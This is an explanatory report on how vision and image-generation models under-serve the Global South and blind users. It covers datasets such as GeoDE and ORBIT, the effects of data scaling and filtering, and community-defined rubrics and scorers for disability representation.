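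*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone* (De Vries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested several companies' image-recognition services on the Dollar Street dataset. Accuracy was around 15 to 20 percentage points lower for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for items from the United States.

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built the GeoDE dataset by paying people to photograph their own surroundings. Through Appen, a company that recruits data workers, they obtained 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object from more than 4,500 people in six world regions. Workers had to take new photographs, each showing one well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the picture, and try to keep people out of the frame. Appen's staff checked every image. The researchers own the copyright, and the photographers explicitly permitted the use of their images for machine learning.

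Collection was top-down, in that the researchers chose the objects. The countries depended partly on where Appen had workers, so most of the African images come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Workers submitted too few images of stoves until the researchers defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface, which, read literally, leaves out wood and charcoal fires.

On GeoDE, an early version of CLIP was 85.8% accurate for images from Europe and 78.7% for images from Africa. The gaps were larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa. The largest SigLIP model that Wang and colleagues trained on 100 billion image-text pairs reached 96.3% for Europe and 93.6% for Africa. Newer and larger systems have therefore removed much of the regional gap on GeoDE's 40 objects.

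Ramaswamy and colleagues also used GeoDE for training. They trained a simple classifier on 38,353 ImageNet pictures, then replaced 29,820 of those pictures with the same number from GeoDE and trained again. Accuracy on other GeoDE images rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe. Some of this gain must come from the similar style of the training and test pictures. On Dollar Street, which had different photographers, average accuracy across 13 kinds of object rose from 60% to 69%, although accuracy on stoves and dustbins fell.

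Each GeoDE image cost $1.08, so the 29,820 training images cost about $32,000, not counting the researchers' time. The 9-point gain on Dollar Street is much larger than any that Wang and colleagues got in naming its objects by adding 90 billion pairs. The comparison favours GeoDE, because the simple classifier started from a low level and had fewer kinds of object to recognise. Still, it suggests that a modest number of well-chosen photographs can help where adding billions of unselected ones did little.

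### Gender stereotypes and the income gap

More data did not weaken the gender stereotypes that Wang and colleagues measured. The models matched about 85% of randomly chosen ImageNet pictures more closely with the label "Male" than with "Female". For the large model, the figure was 85.0% after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. The team also compared photographs of men and women with pairs of occupations, such as nurse and doctor or secretary and manager, and found that the associations between gender and occupation were no weaker in the model trained on more data. This is to be expected, because a larger random sample of the same web contains the same associations in the same proportions.

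Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling the data reduced differences in accuracy between groups. Their figures support this for regions but not for income. On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst regions narrowed in all three models as the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs. It fell from 5.5 to 4.4 points in the small model, from 4.0 to 2.8 in the medium one, and from 3.0 to 2.7 in the large one. The small model's gap narrowed partly because its accuracy for Europe declined.

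On Dollar Street, the gap between the richest and poorest households hardly changed. It went from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the small model, from 29.8 to 30.4 in the medium one and from 33.0 to 32.1 in the large one. Even increasing the training data from 1 billion pairs to 100 billion reduced the large model's gap by only 0.1 points. After training on the full dataset, that model correctly named 66.1% of objects in homes with more than $1,998 a month, but only 34.1% in homes with up to $200.

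### Telugu, Māori and the effect of upsampling

More data helped rare languages more than others. Wang and colleagues tested how often the models found the right caption for an image, using a benchmark of 3,600 images with captions in 36 languages. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the web pages behind the dataset, which corresponds to about 36 million of the 100 billion pairs. The large model found the right Telugu caption for 3.6% of images after training on 1 billion pairs, 26.9% after 10 billion and 34.7% after 100 billion. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs lowered the large model's average error by 2.8 points across seven rare languages, compared with 1.3 points across the other languages.

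Māori accounts for 0.001% of the pages, or about a million of the 100 billion pairs. The published share is rounded, so the number could be between half a million and 1.5 million. The large model's accuracy in Māori was 0.7%, 1.1% and 0.8% on the three datasets. At the largest scale, it found the right caption for about 30 of the 3,600 images.

Part of the reason is that both training runs used the same amount of computation. The sample of 1 billion pairs contains about 10,000 in Māori, which the model processed 100 times each. The full dataset contains about a million, which it processed once each. Either way, only about a million of the 100 billion pairs processed, counting repeats, were in Māori, so the full dataset added variety but no extra training on Māori.

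Longer training on a larger scrape would increase both. But if Māori's share stayed the same, a dataset would need about 3.6 trillion pairs to contain as many in Māori as this one contains in Telugu. The entire Common Crawl archive has more than 250 billion pages, according to Wang and colleagues.

They also upsampled Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu to 1% of the training examples each and drew the remaining 93% from the original mixture. The table gives the medium model's average accuracy, with the same total computation in every row.

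| Training data | Seven rare languages | Other languages | Western benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs, natural shares | 22.9% | 53.3% | 72.4% |
| 10 billion pairs, upsampled | 28.0% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| 100 billion pairs, natural shares | 25.0% | 54.6% | 73.1% |
| 100 billion pairs, upsampled | 29.9% | 54.3% | 72.5% |

Upsampling helped the seven languages more than collecting another 90 billion pairs did. It lowered scores for the other languages and on the Western benchmarks by less than one point on average.

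The average covers large differences between languages. On the full dataset, upsampling raised the medium model's accuracy at finding Swahili captions from 20.5% to 34.2%, while its accuracy for Hindi stayed at 36.5%. Its accuracy at finding the right image for a Māori caption rose from 0.4% to 3.8%. That is a large relative gain, but 3.8% is still close to useless, even though the model had processed each Māori image-caption pair about 1,000 times.

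### How quality filters remove places and people

Unusually, Wang and colleagues did not filter their dataset for quality. Many web captions have little to do with their images. In the datasets that Udandarao and colleagues studied, between 5% and 36% of captions had no concept in common with their images. To remove such pairs, developers often use CLIP itself to score how closely each image matches its caption, then discard every pair that scores below a chosen threshold.

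Wang and colleagues measured the effect by training medium models on three datasets of 5 billion pairs. One was a random sample of the English pairs, one contained English pairs that CLIP had scored highly, and one contained pairs selected by a second filter that the team had trained on web data. The table shows accuracy after each model had processed 30 billion pairs.

| Dataset | Western benchmarks | Guess the country, Dollar Street | Name the object, Dollar Street | Name the landmark, GLDv2 |
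|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 76.8% | 27.5% | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| CLIP filter | 77.9% | 17.2% | 48.6% | 53.6% |
| Second filter | 76.6% | 12.2% | 52.9% | 29.8% |

Filtering the data with CLIP raised scores on the Western benchmarks by about 1 point and lowered scores at guessing the country of Dollar Street images by about 10. A developer who tested the filter only on ImageNet would see the gain but miss the loss, which is larger than the 5.8 points the medium model gained from ten times as much data.

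The second filter had more mixed effects. It did the most damage to knowledge of countries and landmarks but slightly improved the naming of household objects. Wang and colleagues' general conclusion that filters reduce cultural diversity is sound, but the harm depends on the filter and on what a user needs the model to recognise.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined what a CLIP filter discards. They applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, the raw web collection of a public project called DataComp, and kept the top-scoring 30%, as DataComp's developers had done. In a sample of the raw data, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed. English therefore makes up about 57% of the filtered data (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30), while only about a fifth of the captions in other languages pass. CLIP learned from English captions,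 so it often cannot tell whether a caption in another language is accurate.

The filter also removed more material from websites in non-Western countries. This was sometimes true even among English captions, though the differences were smaller. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions that mentioned other identities. Images from stock-photo sites passed most often.

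Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for when a filter removes a larger proportion of an already under-represented group. They ran commercial face-analysis software on 100,000 images and studied about 11,000 that contained a single face. Images the software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after.

The pattern did not hold for every group. When the researchers sorted the same faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race, images in the Black group passed more often than images in the much larger White group. The labels are also rough, because software cannot determine a person's gender or race and a caption may mention an identity without describing the person in the picture. The audit does not prove that CLIP penalised these groups directly, since some websites may write poorer captions,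 but the dataset loses the same images either way.

### Balancing concepts within each language

Researchers at Meta developed a selection method that does not use CLIP's scores. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled lists of concepts from Wikipedia and dictionaries in more than 300 languages and counted how many captions mentioned each one. They kept every pair for a rare concept and a random sample of the pairs for a common one. With a threshold of 170,000 captions, for example, the method keeps all the captions for a concept with 5,000 and about 1% of those for a concept with 17 million. The ratio between their caption counts falls from 3,400 to 34.

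A threshold that suits English is too high for a language with less data, because even that language's common concepts would fall below it and crowd out the rare ones. Chuang and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each language, so that rare concepts supply about 6% of the matches in every language.

Adding other languages often makes a model worse in English. In this study, worldwide data lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a medium-sized model from 79.5% to 78.8%. A larger model improved from 80.4% to 81.3%, but only when the researchers also trained it on 2.3 times as many pairs, which kept the amount of English the same as before. Including the tail without making the model worse in English required more computation as well as better selection.

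Chuang and colleagues also compared English-only and worldwide data with the same large model and the same number of training pairs. Accuracy at naming landmarks rose from 52.8% to 65.8%. On Dollar Street it was 37.2% with either dataset, and rose only to 37.9% with 2.3 times as much training. (Scores on Dollar Street differ widely between this study and that of Wang and colleagues, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.)

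The difference between landmarks and household objects probably reflects what people put on the web. Visitors and local people photograph a landmark and write its name in the caption, often in the local language. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people have more reason to upload exciting or unusual pictures than mundane ones, and a household without internet access may upload none. Better selection can recover more of the temple images that earlier datasets discarded, but it can't add household objects, such as stoves, that nobody has photographed.

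## Blind people's recordings of their own belongings: ORBIT

Blind people own many things that seldom appear in photographs on the web, such as white canes, Braille displays and sensors that warn when a cup is nearly full. The photographs they take also differ from other people's, because it is hard to check that a picture is sharp, well lit and shows the right thing without seeing it. In 2020 and 2021, blind and partially sighted people filmed their belongings for a project called ORBIT. Microsoft funded the project, and its researchers worked with colleagues from Oxford, Cambridge and City, University of London. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting dataset of 3,822 videos of 486 objects.

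The researchers wanted to make a "teachable" object recogniser possible, because existing apps could find common things such as a chair but could not tell one person's keys from another's. To build one, developers first train a general model on many people's objects. A user then films and names a few of their own things, and the model adapts to those. When the user later points the phone at a table or shelf, the app names any of them it finds. This is few-shot learning, because the model gets only a handful of examples of each object.

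### Filming without seeing the picture

The team asked for videos because a blind person taking a single photograph may miss the object, while a 20-second video contains about 600 frames, some of which will probably show it. Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) describe in *Disability-first Dataset Creation* how they developed the filming method during visits to eight blind and partially sighted people at home.

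Contributors recorded "clean" videos to train the recogniser and "clutter" videos to test it. For a clean video, the contributor put the object alone on a clear surface and kept one hand beside it as an anchor. They held the phone close to the object, started recording and slowly drew the phone back to their body at shoulder height. They then turned the object, brought the phone back to the anchor hand and repeated the movement for another side. The app ticked every five seconds to show when to turn the object. A clutter video showed the object among other things, as it would be when somebody was looking for it.

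In the first phase, from May to July 2020, the team asked people in the UK to film ten objects each, including two large or immovable ones. The team offered a £50 voucher for 80 videos, eight of each object. The team hoped for 100 contributors and got 48. Another 43 people gave up after receiving the instructions, and 21 downloaded the app but recorded nothing. Only two contributors finished all the videos for ten objects, and 17 did not finish all eight videos for any object.

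Contributors said they struggled to think of ten objects. They had studied the instructions at length but could not remember all the techniques, which differed for small and large objects. Some worried about quality and recorded far more than necessary. Others recorded no clutter videos, so the researchers could not test a model on their objects.

### Asking for less

The team ran small experiments to see which parts of the task they could drop. A model that learned each object from one clean video was 36.2% accurate on the test videos. Accuracy rose to 43.6% with two videos and 46.6% with four, but was 46.3% with six, so the fifth and sixth videos didn't help. Limiting the training data to five objects per person lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 41.2%, a loss the team accepted. They also dropped a technique in which contributors panned across a scene. Accuracy on those videos was only 27.2%,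 because the object was out of view much of the time.

In the second phase, contributors from several English-speaking countries had to film five objects in seven videos each, for a total of 35 videos instead of 80. They recorded the clutter videos first, where they normally kept the object, so they no longer had to arrange a scene. Theodorou and colleagues report that most contributors now completed their videos.

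The change in payment was less successful. The first contributors had mostly been people who already used AI apps. The team decided to stress the benefit to blind people as a whole, and replaced the voucher with a £25 donation to a charity of the contributor's choice. Several contributors complained that they wanted to be paid for their work. For the final round, a charity recruited people through its prepare-for-work programme and paid each of them the equivalent of £25. That round brought 957 videos from 31 people, compared with 423 from 21 people in the donation round. The charity also gave technical help, so the payment may not explain the difference. The second phase still attracted only 52 contributors, well short of the target, which the team had already cut from 300 to 125.

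A researcher watched every video, at about 100 an hour, and sent back any that showed a name, a face or a card with a scannable code. An object only had to be visible at some point in its video. The team accepted blurred or badly framed videos because they wanted models to work on the kind of videos blind people make.

97 people contributed 4,733 usable videos. To test a recogniser, the researchers needed at least two clean videos and one clutter video of each object, and this rule excluded everything that 20 people had sent. Of the remaining 77 people, 12 had contributed only one object. The researchers merged their contributions with others', which left 67 "users" with at least three objects each. Descriptions of ORBIT therefore often give the number of contributors as 67.

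### How much say contributors had

Hall and colleagues classify ORBIT as top-down, and the term fits both the filming and the annotation. The researchers set the task, the technique, the number of videos and the payment. Contributors chose objects that mattered to them, named them, and could delete and re-record their videos. The team also redesigned the task in response to contributors' difficulties, but the researchers decided what to change.

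Contributors did not control the finished dataset. The consent documents stated that it would be public and explained how to withdraw. Anyone can now download it. Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that contributors may see their work disappear into a "dark hole" with no direct benefit to them. They suggest including disabled researchers in such projects and ensuring that the community receives useful technology in return.

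Because contributors chose which objects to film, ORBIT includes talking-book players, guide-dog harnesses and liquid level sensors as well as keys and remote controls. When the researchers grouped similar objects, more than half of the groups contained only one object, so the dataset itself has a long tail.

### Did models improve?

Massiceti and colleagues trained four kinds of few-shot model on videos from 44 users and tested them on videos from 17 other users. For comparison, they trained the same models on Meta-Dataset, a standard few-shot collection with about twenty times as many images as ORBIT has frames. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each model classified the object correctly.

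| Model | Trained on Meta-Dataset, clean test | Trained on ORBIT, clean test | Trained on ORBIT, clutter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNets | 59.0% | 65.2% | 50.3% |
| CNAPs | 51.9% | 66.2% | 51.5% |
| MAML | 42.6% | 70.6% | 51.7% |
| FineTuner | 61.0% | 69.5% | 53.7% |

Training on blind people's videos raised accuracy on clean videos by 6 to 28 points. Some of this gain must come from the training and test videos sharing a filming method, as with the GeoDE photographs that Ramaswamy and colleagues collected. But a recogniser's users would film in much the same way, so the similarity is partly an advantage here.

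Accuracy in cluttered scenes, where people would use the recogniser, was only 50–54%. A perfect model would have scored about 95%, because the object was out of view in the remaining frames. Accuracy also varied widely between users, and for some, ProtoNets identified the right object in only about a quarter of frames. The researchers had shrunk every frame to 84 by 84 pixels to save memory, so these figures are a low baseline that could be exceeded.

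### People without an iPhone

ORBIT's app ran only on Apple devices and its instructions were in English, which excluded many blind people. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the work in India, where over 90% of smartphone users have Android phones. The researchers adapted Find My Things, a later teachable recogniser, to run on Android in Hindi and English. In 2023, twelve blind and partially sighted people used the adapted version to film 76 objects.

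The objects included steel drinking glasses, bangles and hair oil. One man filmed a belan, a rolling pin, because he wanted to include something distinctively Indian and expected an app to call it a stick. Some contributors tried to film larger things, such as a bicycle, but could not frame them.

The 12 contributors could choose between 500 rupees (about £5) and six months' use of the app's finding feature. Three chose the feature. The researchers interviewed two of them, and neither had ever used it. The work took 3.5 hours on average, and only four contributors supplied the ten objects requested. Half of the contributors reported that the app drained or overheated their phones.

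Deciding what to keep private was harder than applying a rule about names and faces. One contributor knowingly filmed two trophies that showed his full name and workplace address, because he was proud of them. The team blurred these details, which protected him but overrode his choice to show them. Checking and labelling 587 videos took the lead author 300 hours, or about half an hour each.

Although this version reached people whom ORBIT had missed, 11 of the 12 participants lived in India's largest cities and ten had university degrees. Participants needed their own Android phone, at least a year's experience with its screen reader, and enough mobile data to upload the videos. India and colleagues warn that such requirements select the most privileged members of an under-represented group. They did not test a model on the new videos, so it isn't known how much the dataset would improve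 recognition in Indian homes.

### What CLIP failed to recognise

ORBIT also made it possible to test models trained on web images. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), Massiceti, Longden and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP on ORBIT and on VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people had sent to an app with questions about them. For comparison, they also tested the models on two collections of web photographs, MS-COCO and Open Images.

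CLIP's average accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the blind users' images. Every version of CLIP had a gap, ranging from 6.7 to 22.8 points, and it was usually smaller for larger models. Each test had the same number of possible answers, but the collections contain different objects, and some are harder to name. The kind of photograph may therefore not account for all 15 points.

A comparison within ORBIT is more informative because blind people took all the images. Annotators classed 55 of the objects as disability objects, which help blind people (such as canes and dog leads), and the other 431 as objects that everyone uses. CLIP had to pick the right name from 20, so random guessing would be 5% accurate. On clean frames, CLIP was 41.8% accurate for disability objects and 58.9% for the others. On cluttered frames, it was 25.8% accurate for disability objects and 50.9% for the others.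 (The paper's text gives the clean gap as 21.1 points, but that is the average of the clean and cluttered gaps in its table.) The objects that CLIP recognised worst included Braille note-takers, talking-book players and liquid level sensors.

The failures carried over to systems built on CLIP. OWL-ViT, which finds a named object in a picture, located six of ten everyday objects in every test image but did so for only three of ten disability objects. When asked for a "Victor Reader Stream", a talking-book player, the image generator DALL-E 2 produced books or rivers.

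Massiceti and colleagues also estimated how much each picture-quality fault affected accuracy, holding the others constant. Poor lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points on ORBIT and 8 on VizWiz, a hand or another obstruction lowered it by 9 on ORBIT and 14 on VizWiz, and blur lowered it by 11 on ORBIT but only 1 on VizWiz. Most faults lowered accuracy no more for disability objects than for everyday ones, which suggests that CLIP had trouble with canes mainly because of the objects themselves and not because the pictures were bad.

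Accuracy on ORBIT was higher for badly framed images, probably because of how contributors filmed. They began with the phone close to the object, so the early frames often cut off part of it but showed the rest in detail. On VizWiz, where people photographed things as they liked, bad framing lowered accuracy.

Blind people often describe things by touch, as in "plastic cup", and CLIP was also 7.1 points less accurate when a description gave an object's material instead of its colour. Web captions mention colours about four times as often as materials, after adjusting for the number of words on the lists of colour and material terms.

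### Counting canes in captions

To find out why CLIP was worse at recognising disability objects, Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three large web datasets. They used software to extract phrases that name a physical object, such as "park bench", then compiled 222 names for disability objects and 312 for everyday ones and counted how often each appeared in the phrases. In LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion captions, they found 70,939 mentions of disability objects, or about 320 per name, and 1,550,043 of everyday objects, or about 4,970 per name. Everyday objects therefore had 15.6 times as many mentions per name. The ratios for the other two datasets were 16.8 and 16.5.

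The specialised objects are rarer than these averages imply. Spectacles, whose list of names includes "glass" and "frame", accounted for 96% of the mentions of disability objects. The ten names for a guide cane had 79 mentions in total and those for a Braille reader had 8, whereas keys had 31,370. However, the researchers gave each disability object more names, some as unlikely as "speech-enabled labelling device", which biases the average per name downwards.

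The count of 84,568 mentions of cars and vehicles in 2.3 billion captions seems far too low. The search may have counted each distinct phrase only once. If so, the true gap is probably larger, since captions are likely to repeat phrases about common objects more often.

The counts help explain why a bigger scrape did not solve the problem. LAION-2B has nearly six times as many captions as the earlier LAION-400M. Mentions of guide canes rose from 21 to 79, and mentions of keys from 8,770 to 31,370. Both grew a little under fourfold, so canes remained about as rare compared with keys. LAION-2B also has seven times as many phrases naming objects but fewer than four times as many different ones, so much of the additional text repeated what was already in the smaller dataset.

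CLIP's results followed the same pattern. Versions trained on more data recognised both kinds of object better, but the gap between the two kinds stayed roughly constant. The log-linear relationship that Udandarao and colleagues measured would predict this.

### Five photographs instead of a name

CLIP is usually tested on matching images to names, and web captions give it few chances to learn which images match "guide cane". Massiceti and colleagues tried ProtoNets, a method that needs no names. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings. The researchers averaged the embeddings of five images of each object, position by position, to get a "prototype" for that object. They then identified each new image by finding the prototype nearest to its embedding.

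Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the embeddings of the five cane images averaged (8, 2) and those of the umbrella images averaged (5, 6). A new image at (7, 3) is √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 from the cane average and √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 from the umbrella average, so it is classified as the cane. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. This method requires no further training of CLIP.

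The researchers also tried keeping the names and adding descriptions written by GPT-4, a language model. The table shows average accuracy across all 25 versions of CLIP, for the better of two ways of using the descriptions.

| Method | Clean: disability objects | Clean: other objects | Clean: gap | Clutter: disability objects | Clutter: other objects | Clutter: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
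| Name only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| Name and description | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
| Five images | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

On clean frames, five images more than doubled CLIP's accuracy for disability objects and almost closed the gap. This suggests that CLIP could already distinguish a cane from other objects visually and mainly lacked the link between the cane and its name.

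In cluttered scenes, accuracy also doubled for disability objects, but a gap of 14.6 points remained, and even 40 images per object did not reduce it much further. An embedding summarises the whole picture, so the other things on a table probably make the object itself harder to recognise. This is a serious limit on the method because people look for lost things in cluttered places.

The scale of pretraining still mattered when CLIP was given five images. On clean frames, the remaining gap was nine to ten times as large for versions of CLIP trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs as for those trained on more than a billion. The large scrape gave CLIP a general ability to compare images, and the five photographs let it apply that ability to an object the scrape had mostly missed. The cane's owner can take those photographs, which costs much less than retraining a model.

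### Current models

The CLIP versions in these tests are several years old. Many newer apps use multimodal language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Recent tests show that some of the same difficulties persist, but they give no updated figure for the 15-point gap, so its current size is uncertain.

Picture quality remains a problem. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested models on photographs of household products taken by blind and partially sighted people. Blur, poor framing and rotation made products hard for the models to recognise, including some that sighted people could identify from the same photograph, such as a box of macaroni cheese.

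*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) also uses ORBIT to test multimodal models. It groups contributors' labels under general names, so that "my purse", "coin purse" and "wallet for bus pass cards and money" all become "wallet". This makes answers easier to mark. But the videos were collected to help models tell a user's belongings from other people's, and a model can pass this test without being able to do that.

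A model may also name an object correctly without being able to show where it is, which a blind person looking for their keys needs to know. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) tested small models, including versions of Qwen and Gemma with three and four billion parameters, on VizWiz photographs. The models gave competitive answers to questions about the pictures. The researchers then used separate software to outline the part of the picture that each answer referred to, and scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the correct region by the total area the two covered. The scores remained relatively low even with the best outlining software, though larger models may do better.

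## Disability organisations define how they want to be shown

The object recognisers tested with ORBIT only had to name what was in a picture. An image generator makes a new picture from a written description (a prompt), and that picture may include people. It can show a Braille device accurately and still present the blind student using it as lonely or incapable. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at Microsoft asked disabled people and residents of two Indian states what a good picture of their community looks like, then tested whether software could apply those standards to large numbers of images.

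### Why standard scores fail on rare objects

Developers usually score generated images automatically. CLIPScore, a common measure, uses CLIP to measure how closely an image matches its prompt, so it is unreliable for objects that CLIP recognises badly, such as canes and Braille devices. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reports that common measures often give low scores to accurate pictures of assistive devices and high scores to inaccurate ones, such as a Braille display drawn as paper.

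Developers test a score by comparing it with people's judgements of a range of images. Johnson, Hamna and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *To Make Text-to-Image Models that Work for Marginalized Communities*, that this check fails for rare concepts. Few people have the knowledge to judge these images, so researchers cannot simply hire more judges. Generators also seldom produce the necessary mixture of good and bad pictures, a problem the paper calls "shades of bad". Rare cultural objects pose the same problem. In *Cure* (2025), a study of cultural gaps in image generators, the prompt "ceramic diyas" gave varied and accurate pictures, while "jebena, from Ethiopia" gave pictures that did not resemble pottery.

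Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) measured these problems in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They held hour-long online workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group looked at, or heard descriptions of, generated images and real photographs of two objects from its own culture. Participants said which images were fit to show the public and listed what a good picture must include.

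The researchers turned these answers into a rubric for each object, with five to ten yes-or-no criteria that an image must meet in full. A guide cane, for example, must be a stick about five feet long with white sections and a tip, and must not have a curved handle or look like a wooden walking stick. Participants cared whether the object would work and whether viewers would mistake it for something more common. Blind participants objected to walking sticks because their users are mostly sighted.

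For comparison, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. Its rubric for a Braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing Braille, required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person cannot use. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was much closer to the community's, so participants' knowledge made less difference there.

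The researchers then generated 50 images of each object with five image models. A team member and GPT-4o each applied the community's rubric to every image. The last column of the table, calculated from the first, gives the agreement that a judge would reach by rejecting every image.

| Object | Acceptable to the human judge | Accepted by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's agreement with the human | Agreement from rejecting everything |
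|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement was 78–88%, but for five of the six objects, a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed at least as often. Only four pictures of the Braille notetaker and none of the boat were acceptable, so there is almost no way to tell from them whether an automatic judge can recognise a good picture. The guide cane is the only object for which GPT-4o's agreement means much, because it had a reasonable mixture of acceptable and unacceptable pictures.

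The rubrics are more useful for finding out what a generator gets wrong. None of the mridangams generated by DALL-E 3, Flux or Stable Diffusion had the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. Most of those generated by GPT Image-1 failed because of unusual decoration on the drum's body.

Even so, participants disagreed with one another about 33% of the workshop images, and the researchers left the most contested features, such as red reflective tape on a cane, out of the rubrics. The finished rubrics matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the images, but the researchers had used those same images to write them. For workshops of the same length, participants in the UK received £75 and those in India received 500 rupees, or about £5.

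### Four hundred photographs from each organisation

A checklist works better for judging how an image shows a cane than for judging a classroom scene, where the mood and the way people treat each other also matter. Thieme and colleagues therefore asked three disability organisations to use photographs to define good representation. One works with more than 3,000 blind and partially sighted learners in Kenya. Another, also in Kenya, has over 600 members of short stature. The third, in the United States, has over 7,500 members, mostly people with dwarfism and their families. The researchers chose these disabilities because an internal review of images from 662 prompts had found more faults in pictures of blind people and people with dwarfism.

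In each organisation, one person volunteered as project lead and worked on the project three days a week for three months, or about 39 working days. Each organisation signed a contract to receive financial support in return for taking part in the research, supplying 400 annotated photographs and agreeing to release them publicly. The researchers have not published the amount, so outsiders can't judge whether it covered the leads' time or that of the members who helped. Three of the paper's 17 authors work for disability organisations.

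Each lead began with a "pinboard" of about ten photographs and explained why each one represented the community well. The lead then laid out a magazine with a cover and five feature pages, which meant choosing the main themes. After consulting members, the lead collected the 400 photographs, which the researchers call a Community Library. The researchers suggested five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 photographs, so that no subject would dominate a model trained on the library.

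For each photograph, the lead explained why it was a good representation and drew labelled boxes around up to five important people, animals or objects. GPT-4o turned the explanation and the photograph into a prompt for generating a similar scene. The leads also chose the vocabulary. The Kenyan organisation preferred "people of short stature" and the American one "people with dwarfism".

All three organisations included work as a theme but wanted different images. The American lead chose people doing ordinary jobs. The lead for people of short stature chose leaders, such as a politician, alongside bartenders and tea pickers. The lead for blind people chose a DJ and a photographer. For education, the same lead wanted learners with their hands on a Braille device, often beside sighted classmates. That lead had struggled to find any suitable picture online, where the usual image was of a white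 man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog.

The American lead said that good representation should include some images of people staring at someone with dwarfism, because that remains part of members' lives. The lead also re-cropped a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism to include the audience, who were members too. Without the audience, the picture might have suggested that outsiders were laughing at the performers.

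### How the organisations reached agreement

The leads organised their own consultations, and these differed a great deal.

| Organisation | People consulted | Groups missing | Change to the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people, Kenya | 16 people from Nairobi, at a full-day workshop | Rural members, younger children, students | High |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 57 people, in online interviews and group meetings | Elderly members | Medium |
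| People with dwarfism, US | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ members, the inclusion director, the young adults' coordinator | Low |

The themes changed least where the lead consulted only board members and committee chairs. Three cases are too few to show that the choice of people caused this, but those who already run an organisation are probably less likely to challenge its picture of itself. No students attended the Nairobi workshop, even though the organisation exists mainly to serve learners.

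A disagreement arose at the workshop over pictures of blind people in the countryside. Some city-dwellers feared that these would reinforce stereotypes, but recognised that leaving them out would exclude rural members. The lead proposed asking rural members and holding another workshop if the disagreement continued. On visits to rural areas, the lead met many blind farmers, which the organisation had not expected, and added farming as a sub-theme. More than 50 people helped to produce and review this organisation's photographs.

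Consent also had to be negotiated. Blind members in Kenya agreed to exclude photographs that showed strangers and to ask relatives and other people they knew for permission. Schools helped get permission from children's guardians. In the United States, adults donated photographs of themselves as children, so they did not need a guardian's consent.

The libraries were less balanced than the researchers had planned. The blind people's organisation found only seven photographs for its sub-theme on the digital economy and 13 for farming. The American organisation used three themes instead of five. There are about 400 kinds of dwarfism, and it wanted more pictures of the rare ones. A collection of 400 photographs can therefore have a long tail, as ORBIT does.

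### A model trained on one person's ratings

Photographs can show what an organisation wants, but they don't provide a way to score new images. Researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere built an automatic judge for each organisation, described in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). They ran 100 prompts from each library through three image generators, which produced about 300 images per library. The project lead rated each image from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

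The leads gave one overall rating because they found it hard to separate representation from image quality. They also found it hard to choose between two bad images, such as one that made an adult with a disability look like a child and one that left the disability out.

The researchers then fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a model with 4.6 billion parameters, to predict the ratings. They used 70% of the images for training and the rest to select the best version. Each of the three models, which they call Community Scorers, took less than three and a half hours to train on a single processor. One community supplied fewer ratings than planned, and its scorer was unreliable.

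For the final test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts about blindness and 40 about dwarfism. The same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting images per community. Some prompts had little to do with the organisation concerned. The Kenyan lead for blind people, for example, had to rate pictures of "a blind cowboy riding on the plain".

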